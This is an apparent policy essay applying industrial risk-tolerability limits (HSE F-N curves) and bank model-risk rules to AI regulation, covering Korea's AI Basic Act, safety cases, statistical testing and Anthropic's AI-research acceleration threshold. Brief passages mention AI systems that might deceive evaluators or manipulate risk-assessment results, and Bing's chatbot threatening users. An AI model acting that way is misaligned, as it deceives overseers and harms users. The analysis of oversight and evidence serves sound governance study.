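The figure for large accidents comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous installations close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE derived its criterion from that level of risk. It warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

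### The curve of frequency against deaths

A single frequency limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people does not specify how much rarer accidents that kill 500 should be. Engineers therefore draw an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. A second line shows the highest frequency the regulator will tolerate at each N, and the plant fails to meet the limit if any part of its curve is above that line.

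HSE published only one point on the limit line. If F₅₀ is the 1 in 5,000 allowed for 50 deaths, the rest of the line can be written as

F(N) = F₅₀ × (50 ÷ N)^a,

where a sets how steeply the limit falls. If a is 1, the limit falls in proportion to deaths, and an accident that kills 500 may happen once in 50,000 years. If a is 2, the limit falls with the square of deaths, and the same accident may happen only once in 500,000 years.

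Suppose a chemical plant could have three kinds of accident. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that kills 5 people, a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 60, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 600. The frequencies in the second column are slightly higher than these because each also counts any larger accidents.

| Deaths | Plant's frequency of at least this many | Proportional limit | Squared limit |
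|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 60 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 600 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 720,000 |

The plant meets the proportional limit everywhere. It fails the squared limit at 600 deaths, where its accidents are about seven times too frequent.

The individual test measures the risk to each person from the same plant. Together, the three accidents are expected to kill 0.017 people a year. If 30,000 neighbours share that risk equally, each has a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1.8 million, which is broadly acceptable. But suppose one maintenance worker regularly climbs into a tank and has a 1 in 500 chance of dying there each year. His risk is over the limit for workers, and making the explosions rarer would not reduce it. The operator could protect him by sending in a machine instead, but the neighbours would be no safer.

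*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) argues that companies often confuse the individual and societal tests. One mistake is to reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, ten people together may bear only 1 in a million. But the number of other people in danger matters only to the societal test, because it doesn't change how much risk one person should have to bear. Another mistake is to compare the risk from a single hazard with the individual limit, which is meant to cover everything that endangers a person.

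### Whether the limit should fall faster than deaths rise

The proportional rule allows the same average number of deaths a year from accidents of every size. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years and 500 deaths once in 50,000 years both average 0.01 deaths a year. Under the squared rule, the average for the larger accident would have to fall to 0.001, so a regulator who adopts that rule treats a death in a large accident as worse than a death in a small one.

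HSE's lawyers have given this view some support. According to *COMAH Safety Reports*, HSE's guidance on major accident hazards, they advise that deciding whether a precaution costs too much should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An accident that kills millions could also destroy the hospitals and institutions needed for recovery, which supports a steeper limit on accidents of that size. This argument is weak for an accident that kills 500, because a country the size of Britain can survive that with its hospitals and government intact.

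The main objection is that a steeper rule can lead to more deaths. Suppose the plant's owner can afford either to eliminate the 5-death accident, which would save an average of 0.005 lives a year, or to halve the chance of the 600-death accident, which would save 0.003. The proportional rule allows the first choice because the plant is already within its limit. The squared rule gives the owner more reason to choose the second, even though halving the chance would still not be enough to comply. A squared limit that matches the proportional one at 50 deaths is also less strict for smaller accidents, and would let this plant kill five people once in 50 years instead of once in 500.

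HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, extended the 50-death point in proportion to deaths. It noted that recent research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths when deciding how much more an operator should do.

The same guidance contains another way to be stricter about serious dangers. It valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that operators close to the limit should spend up to ten times what a precaution is worth. A regulator could raise that multiple for large accidents without changing the limit. This seems better than the squared rule for most industrial accidents, because an operator could still point to cheaper ways of saving more lives.

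The guidance also shows that the societal limit was weaker in practice than the individual one. HSE's policy then was to encourage operators to make affordable improvements voluntarily, but not to force them to reduce a purely societal risk. Stanley and colleagues report that most respondents to a 2007 consultation wanted societal risk taken into account, but that the chemical industry worried about competing with foreign firms under stricter rules. In 2018 the government had still not decided how to account for societal risk in practice.

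### A model that could kill a million people

Now suppose an AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, who could be anyone in a world of 8 billion. Each person's yearly risk is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000) = 1 in 80 million.

The risk to each person is 80 times lower than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so the model easily passes the individual test. The proportional societal limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year, and the model exceeds it by a factor of 10,000. Under the squared rule, the limit would be 1 in 2 trillion a year, which is too small to be of practical use.

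The individual test is almost useless for a danger shared by the whole world. A model could have an 80% chance each year of killing a million people and still leave each person's risk at 1 in 10,000, the limit for the public. The test was designed for people who live near a plant, and it works there because the victims of a large accident would come from a small population, which makes each person's risk high.

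Without the rest of the line, HSE's published point would also allow this model. It permits a chance of up to 1 in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more, and this model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million. Any rule with a single cut-off has this weakness, including California's definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Regulators can use a cut-off to identify which dangers to examine, but a limit on their probability has to become stricter as the possible toll rises.

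Nobody should take the factor of 10,000 literally, because it comes from taking a line based on a judgement about Canvey Island and extending it from 50 deaths to a million. But even if ministers would tolerate a risk 100 times higher than the line suggests, the model's risk would still be 100 times too high.

Someone who adds up harms could object that the limit ignores the model's benefits. The model is expected to cause 100 deaths a year, but if it also helped to develop medicines that saved 1,000 people a year, banning it would lead to 900 more deaths a year on average. HSE's framework allows risks above the limit for exceptional reasons, but a regulator who accepted this reason would be weighing totals again. Limiting access to vetted users would be better, as with the model that could diagnose baffling illnesses, provided that they could still develop most of the medicines.

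A regulator would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. HSE assesses each industrial site as a whole, and most people live near no more than one. But everybody in the world would be exposed to every dangerous model. If ten companies each had a model that just met a limit of 1 in 100 million, the combined risk would be ten times the limit. The regulator would have to set a total for all the models and divide it among the companies, perhaps 1 in a billion each, and reduce the shares when another company arrived.

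### Extra capital for the most important banks

Bank regulators also combine a rule for each firm with one for the system, and they do it without estimating how likely a crisis is. Under the Basel III standards, which regulators agreed after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank's common equity (the shareholders' money that takes losses first) must equal at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted for risk. This helps protect the bank's own depositors and lenders. The few dozen banks that regulators class as globally important must hold extra equity worth 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, because their failure would hurt people who never dealt with them. Leaving other buffers aside, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge needs $45 billion under the first rule and another $20 billion under the second.

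Regulators base a bank's surcharge on its size, its ties to other institutions, its business abroad, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. These factors measure the damage its failure would do rather than the chance that it will fail, which is much harder to estimate. An AI regulator could copy this by requiring more testing and tighter security as more people and products come to depend on a model. It could also apply the idea to hiring software that many employers in one city share.

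The comparison with banks no longer holds after a failure, because a bank's extra capital can absorb losses that would otherwise fall on others, but no reserve can undo a million deaths. For catastrophic harm, the extra requirement therefore has to go into prevention.

### Two tracks in Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has separate rules for serious harm to one person and for total harm to society. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, calls it the first general AI law in the world to take full effect. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, but the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

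The first track covers "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines a system as high-impact if it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in one of the listed areas. These include hiring, loan assessment and grading school students, as well as nuclear facilities and drinking water. The company responsible must manage risks, plan how to explain results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records.

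The second track covers systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold California also uses. Park explains that a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk that could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor accidents and send the results to the science ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both tracks, in which case both sets of duties apply. A frontier model that a bank uses to assess loans might be an example.

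Both tracks are triggers, and neither sets a level of risk above which a company must stop, so Korea has copied industrial safety's two-part structure without its limits. Few systems seem to meet either trigger so far. No Korean model had reached 10^26 operations when Park wrote, and only a few American ones were thought to have. The ministry's guidelines also confine the high-impact class largely to systems that act without human involvement, such as fully automated hiring, and officials have said that little besides highly automated cars currently qualifies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises the ministry for declining to add any new areas to the list.

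The first track also has trouble protecting the people it seems designed for. The Act requires companies to protect and inform "users", but if a manufacturer buys hiring software and uses it to reject an applicant, the guidelines count the manufacturer as the user. The developer then has duties to the manufacturer, which could have protected itself by contract, while the applicant gets little beyond a recommendation that companies consider people like her. The one provision that covers everyone affected, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, requires companies only to make an effort and carries no penalty.

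A lender that builds its own software could escape the Act more completely. At a November seminar reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that such a lender might argue that it provides customers with loans, not AI. On that reading, it would be neither a developer nor a provider under the Act, and might not have to tell applicants that software had assessed them. Kang said the law should be clear enough to exclude this reading, but did not say the reading was correct.

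Enforcement is also light. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide, officials will generally not investigate or fine anyone for at least the first year unless there is serious harm, such as a death.

These weaknesses come mostly from drafting and from the ministry's wish to spare industry, so they do not show that two tracks are a bad idea. Korea's presidential council on AI has asked the ministry to change "user" to "affected person", and members of parliament want to extend both tracks. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between late June and early August. One would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would expand the high-impact list to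 include AI that assigns and manages work.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) recommends dropping the computing threshold because computing power does not reliably predict risk. It recommends that Korea's AI safety institute instead test systems in high-impact sectors after release and publish the findings. Testing after release would suit loan software, whose mistakes regulators can find and correct, but it would be much less suitable for a model that might help to start a pandemic, because the pandemic could be the first clear evidence of failure.

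### Four dimensions instead of one number

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing which systems to regulate based on four features: how much the decision matters (severity), whether people can avoid the system or contest its use (voluntariness), how widely organisations use it (scale), and which groups bear the harm (distribution).

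They are concerned with fairness, and they think no single threshold works for it. A program that helps allocate organs for transplant may need very little computing power, but patients cannot choose another program, and some could die if it is biased. They accept that computing power may be a rough guide to catastrophic risks. They also want regulators to examine the whole system, including the people who use it. New York City's law on hiring tools exempted those with human oversight, although studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias.

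Industrial safety regulation already accounts for all four features. HSE's limits concern death, the most severe harm. The limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. The F-N curve deals with scale, and the action against landlords dealt with distribution. But HSE does not combine the four features into one score, and Raman and colleagues do not say how a regulator should combine them for AI.

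The way a regulator combines ratings can decide which systems it covers. Suppose it rates severity, lack of choice, scale and unequal distribution from 1 to 5. The organ program gets 5, 5, 1 and 4, an average of 3.75. A frontier model that could cause a worldwide disaster gets 5, 5, 5 and 1, an average of 4. A shopping assistant with 500 million users gets 1, 2, 5 and 2, an average of 2.5. If the cut-off were an average of 3.8, the organ program would not be covered, because few hospitals use it. If a 5 on any feature were enough, the shopping assistant would face the full set of duties. A more sensible rule would cover a system if its harm is severe and people cannot avoid it, or if its harm is severe and very widespread. The first condition covers the organ program and the second covers the frontier model. The regulator would then use the distribution rating to decide which groups to test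 separately.

### Where the method fails for AI

The first difficulty is setting such limits for harms involving jobs and loans. HSE proposes numbers only for a narrow class of risks, mainly risks of death. Even for those, it says there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, for example, the death of a child with that of an elderly person. A regulator who wanted to put lost jobs on an F-N curve would have to decide how many equal a death, without a precedent like Canvey Island to guide the decision.

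HSE's treatment of toxic substances is a better model. Scientists often cannot say how likely a given exposure is to cause illness, so HSE sets exposure limits one substance at a time. Where scientists can find no safe level, HSE chooses the lowest exposure that employers can reasonably achieve in the work where control is hardest. An AI regulator could set one maximum rate of wrongful refusals for mortgages and another for job applications, basing each on what good systems achieve and applying it to every group large enough to measure. The regulator would not have to compare a mortgage with a job, but it would still have to estimate how many refusals were wrong, which is difficult when a refused borrower never gets the chance to repay.

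For catastrophes, the unit is clear enough, but the frequencies are unknown. Engineers can use decades of records on valves, pipes and pumps to estimate how often a chemical tank will fail. Nobody has such records for disasters caused by AI, and people who misuse a model change their methods when a developer adds safeguards. No feasible period of trouble-free use could show that the yearly chance of a million deaths was below 1 in 100 million.

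HSE met a similar objection when it published its views on nuclear risk. Many experts thought such risks were too uncertain to quantify and too hard for most people to grasp. HSE published them anyway because it believed the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks. That is a good reason to publish estimates of AI risk too, along with their uncertainty, but it does not show that they are accurate enough to decide whether to grant a licence.

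A strict limit can sometimes give an answer even when the chance of disaster is uncertain. If the true chance of the million-death disaster were 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 10,000, the model would still fail the proportional test. But a safe model might also fail, because its developer could not prove that it was safe. If a regulator demanded such proof, the limit would become a ban on any model that could conceivably kill a million people.

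HSE avoids this in industry by starting with precautions. Operators must meet the standard of recognised good practice whatever their risk estimates show, and the estimates help to decide whether that is enough. An AI regulator could likewise require secure storage of models, outside testing and gradual release for any model with the relevant capabilities, and use the F-N line to decide how much further to go as the possible toll rises. But good practice in the chemical industry has built up over decades of accidents, while in frontier AI it is only a few years old, and the companies that have to follow it wrote much of it.

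## Judging both kinds of evidence by one standard

A limit on risk, whether for one person or for society, is only useful if somebody can show that a system is within it. An employer can count how often its CV screener makes mistakes, but a developer cannot wait for pandemics to happen to measure the risk that its system will help cause one. The same standard can still apply to both kinds of evidence, because sound tests of either risk share most of their steps and can be cheated in most of the same ways.

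### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. British regulators already require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The operator states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each.

For a CV screener, the main claim might be that the software is good enough to make a first selection of applicants for warehouse jobs at one company. The provider could support this by showing that the software seldom rejects qualified people from any group of applicants, and that recruiters correct its mistakes when someone reports them. An inspector who doubts the conclusion can see which of these claims to challenge. The case would not cover using the same software to select nurses.

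In a safety case, a developer has to explain why its test results matter. Suppose a frontier model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. That is reassuring if an attacker gets only one try, but an attacker who gets a thousand would probably succeed, so the safety case has to include the number of tries.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, takes a similar approach. In the version in force since July, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model is too dangerous. It therefore recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety whenever a model reaches a capability threshold. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons, its developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become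 significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge.

Outside judges are necessary because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating AI research. In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

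### Seven steps for a screener and a frontier model

A shared standard could have seven steps. The table fills them in for two invented cases.

| Step | CV screener | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | It rejects few qualified applicants for warehouse jobs | Public release will not make a mass-casualty biological attack much more likely |
| Fix the limit before testing | It may reject at most 10% of qualified applicants, overall and in each large group | It may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack |
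| Name the baseline | Recruiters reading the same CVs | What attackers could do without AI |
| State the uncertainty | A 95% upper bound from a random sample | A range for each stage of an attack, with reasons |
| Get an independent check | An auditor repeats the test on new applications | Outside experts see all the evidence and attack the safeguards |
| Monitor after release | Interview a random few of the people it rejects | Watch for attempts at misuse and new ways around the safeguards |
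| Set conditions for withdrawal | The error rate stays over the limit after a repair | Someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards that the developer cannot quickly close |

The limit must be set before the test so that a provider cannot loosen it to fit a bad result. European law does not yet set a number, and Teichmann observes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that this leaves open how much bias or intrusion on privacy is acceptable. In the meantime, a regulator could at least require each provider to register its own limit before seeing any results. Customers and journalists could then compare a provider that promised 5% with one that promised 20%.

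Whether a screener is acceptable can depend on the baseline as well as the limit. If recruiters wrongly reject 6% of qualified applicants, a screener that wrongly rejects 8% is within the limit but does worse than the recruiters. The rule should specify whether the screener has to meet the limit, beat the recruiters or do both. Developers of frontier models may be tempted to use a competitor's product as the baseline. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the trust that oversees it must approve the report. This is a useful safeguard, though both bodies are part of the company's own governance.

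The policy's conditions for outside reviewers are stricter. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with companies like it. They see the risk report with almost nothing removed and publish their criticisms. But the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, so the review is advisory. For a model that could kill thousands of people, someone outside the company should be able to block its deployment.

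The last step is the easiest to leave vague, because withdrawing a product as promised can be very expensive. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. The company replaced that approach in February 2026 because it reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety argument if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

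Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing on its own. But whether it stops a dangerous model depends partly on what its rivals are doing, and outsiders cannot easily check its view of them. A regulator that applied the same condition to every developer would remove most of the reason for the exception. Hiring vendors could similarly argue that they would lose customers to careless competitors, and a regulator could respond by applying the same condition to every vendor.

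### How much a clean test record proves

If a system fails in a share p of cases, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate we cannot rule out is the one for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

when n is large. With no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is probably under 1%. A claim of under 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 tests.

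Short records prove much less than people tend to think. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it was lost in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. By the exact formula, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

The rule suits faults that should almost never happen, such as a screener losing an application because of its file format. Wrongful rejections are more common, so the auditor has to count them. Suppose experienced recruiters read a random sample of applications without seeing what the screener decided. They find 400 qualified people, of whom the screener rejected 32, or 8%. The 95% upper bound is about 10.5%, so the provider has not shown that the screener meets the 10% limit. If the recruiters had found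 800 qualified people and the screener had rejected the same 8%, the upper bound would be about 9.7%, and the screener would pass.

Each group needs its own sample. If 40 of the 400 qualified applicants were over 55 and the software rejected three of them, its measured error rate for that group would look acceptable at 7.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 18%. A small employer will never have enough applicants for a more precise estimate, so the vendor should run this test.

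Recruiters can also misjudge a CV, and then the test measures agreement with their mistakes. The employer could reduce this problem by interviewing a random 2% of the people the software rejects. With 10,000 rejections, the employer would hold 200 interviews and learn about candidates it would otherwise never have met.

None of this works if failures happen at the same time. The exam marker in the first section that gives everyone a wrong grade in one year out of 100 could mark 100,000 scripts perfectly in a good year, but those scripts would count as only one trial when testing for that fault.

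### When nobody can count the failures

By the same formula, confirming the previous section's limit of 1 in 100 million a year would take 300 million years without a disaster. A developer has to model the danger instead, by dividing the path to a disaster into stages, testing the stages it can, and asking experts to estimate the rest, as in the expected-harm model for cyberattacks.

Suppose experts expect 20 serious attempts a year to build a biological weapon with the model's help. They think 5% of the attackers would get past its safeguards and 1% of those would succeed in the laboratory. The yearly chance of an attack is then

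20 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01, or 1 in 100.

To meet the table's limit of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to reduce the share of attackers who get past the safeguards to 0.5%. By the 3 ÷ n rule, it could show this with 600 independent attempts with no successes.

But each of those attempts would have to resemble a whole campaign by a determined attacker, so running 600 of them would be very expensive. Testing single requests is far cheaper but proves less. If a safeguard fails once in 10,000 requests, and the failures are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 requests has a 9.5% chance of getting through. Testers also cannot try methods that nobody has invented yet, so a clean result covers only known attacks, and the developer has to repeat the test as new ones appear.

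The number of attempts and the success rate in the laboratory are still guesses. A developer should report how wrong each guess would have to be to change the conclusion. Readers could then see that a screener's 8% and a weapons estimate of 1 in 1,000 are very different kinds of number, even if a form lists them together.

A frontier model may even influence the evidence about itself. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being capable of deception. In that case, it recommends "very high evidentiary standards" and careful study of whether the AI systems have manipulated the results. An auditor of a simple CV screener has to guard against deception by the vendor but not by the software.

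### Evidence that one person can challenge

A rejected applicant cannot learn from a low error rate whether the software was wrong about her. The employer can give her reasons and a proper hearing only if the system records each decision as it is made. A provider that has only an average error rate cannot reconstruct her case later.

Appeals also help with monitoring, though they do not measure the error rate. If 200 applicants appeal and 60 succeed, that does not mean the software is wrong 30% of the time, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and most rejected applicants never do. But if the success rate jumps from 30% to 50% after an update, the employer should find out why.

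People exposed to a catastrophic risk have no real way to appeal. Someone whose chance of dying in a pandemic has risen slightly can't identify the decision that raised it, and by the time she could, it would be too late. Everyone depends on whoever examined the evidence beforehand, so the independent check matters more for a frontier model than for a tool that screens applicants, because thousands of applicants may each notice something an auditor missed.

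### How banks check their models

American banks already use several of the seven steps. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other regulators on 17 April, replaces the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The new guidance covers complex quantitative models, including many that banks use to score borrowers.

Under the guidance, a bank generally starts with a clear statement of what a model is for, and validates the model before first using it. Validation has three parts: reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness (its design, data and assumptions), compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change. If a model predicted that 4% of a group of borrowers would default and 7% did, the bank would consider adjusting or rebuilding it. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation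 is complete, it should consider restricting the model or monitoring it more closely.

The most useful idea in the guidance is "effective challenge", which means that a model's critics must have the expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Many AI audits would fail the last requirement. Under the guidance, banks should also assess their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can go wrong at the same time. A bank can do this only for its own models, so it would not discover that every other local lender had bought the same scoring model.

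However, the guidance has large gaps as a complete evidence standard. It defines model risk by adverse financial consequences, and each bank sets its own performance thresholds. Wrongly refusing a reliable borrower costs the bank a little interest, but the borrower may be unable to buy a house. Comparing predictions with real outcomes also leaves her out, because she never got a loan to repay.

The guidance is not enforceable either. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, because both are new and changing quickly. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. The OCC, which regulates national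 banks, says it will request information on how banks use them (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). In the same notice, it withdrew 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The procedure is worth copying for both kinds of AI risk. The limit would have to come from someone who also counts losses to people outside the bank.

### Who has to prove what

The test with 400 qualified applicants can keep the screener off the market or allow it on, depending on who has the burden of proof. If the provider must show that the screener's error rate is below 10%, the screener stays off the market, because the rate could be 10.5%. If the regulator must show that the rate is above 10%, the screener is allowed, because the rate could be as low as 6%.

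Many people want the government to carry the burden of proof. Casper and colleagues collect examples of this for both kinds of harm. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, an adviser on technology policy, similarly thought there was too little evidence of discrimination by AI to justify a policy on it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, takes a more moderate position. It argues that the evidence should meet a high standard if a policy commits a government heavily.

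There are good reasons for such a standard. Rules cost money and can be hard to undo, and a legislature that guesses wrong may spend years guarding against a danger that never comes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that no past data exist to calibrate an estimate of the most extreme risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence first can lead to inaction, and can also stop the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier to study than others. Developers can readily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler associations persist and are harder to detect. And industries under threat of regulation have often called for more research to delay it, as tobacco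 companies did in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies did later.

The paper's solution is to separate two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process rule. Uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. The paper lists 15 process rules, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

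This is convincing for frontier developers, which are few and rich and already do some of these things voluntarily, but less so for hiring software. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models above a computing threshold practically negligible, since at worst a few companies would do some unnecessary paperwork. Colorado's first AI Act applied to far more businesses, and complaints about the cost of assessments and risk programmes helped to defeat it. The tobacco comparison also uses a case in which the danger turned out to be real. It shows that calls for more evidence can be insincere, but not that this one is.

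A more serious limitation is that process rules do not prevent harm by themselves. If the first clear evidence of a danger could be a disaster, a regulator still has reason to restrict access early.

People often use "burden of proof" for two separate duties, producing evidence and persuading. Developers should always have the duty to produce evidence, because they have the model, the records and the staff who understand them. The side with the duty to persuade loses if the evidence is unclear. Which side should have that duty depends on what it would take to get more evidence and how bad a mistake would be.

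The screener's vendor should bear the burden of proof. Doubling the sample costs little, and a vendor that refuses to pay for it probably has a reason to avoid the result. A frontier developer cannot meet such a strict standard, because nobody can prove that a new model will never contribute to a catastrophe. But a regulator could reasonably require the developer to show that its safeguards work against every known route to one. A regulator that wanted to block the model over some further danger would then have to explain how that danger might arise, but should not have to wait for an example.

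### A threshold that Anthropic expected to meet

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a test of several of these steps. The company said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, if automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

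Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a company would have to achieve about an 81-fold gain in one year. The earlier rate must be the fastest that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic therefore had, on paper, a stated claim, a limit and a baseline.

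The result was hard to measure. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version. Both statements are true, but readers of the public report would hardly have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. If the standard had required Anthropic to publish its estimate with a margin of error, everyone would have seen in August that the company could not rule out having crossed the line.

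In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

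METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, and that METR took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The figure of 2.7 that Anterola and colleagues calculated covered only the six months to April.

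An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves open whether progress had doubled, so the verdict again depends on who has the burden of proof. It also depends on what the tests measure, because METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than the messier work that makes up much of research. METR was more definite about the cause. It ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

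Outsiders could not check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. That is much better than silence, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement. After reading the published version, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR, though not on this project, and had not seen the unredacted report.

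Anthropic's account changed quickly while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November it said of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the threshold met, though it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

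A forecast that a model will be dangerous is a reasonable basis for taking precautions, because test scores lag behind the research. If the forecast is wrong, the developer will have spent money on security and monitoring sooner than it needed to. An equally well-supported forecast that a model will be safe would be a much weaker reason to release it, because other people could be harmed if it were wrong. An evidence standard can therefore require less support for a prediction of danger than for a prediction of safety.

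However, this prediction was nearly impossible to examine. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them. The announcement was also not simply an admission against the company's interest, since investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast.

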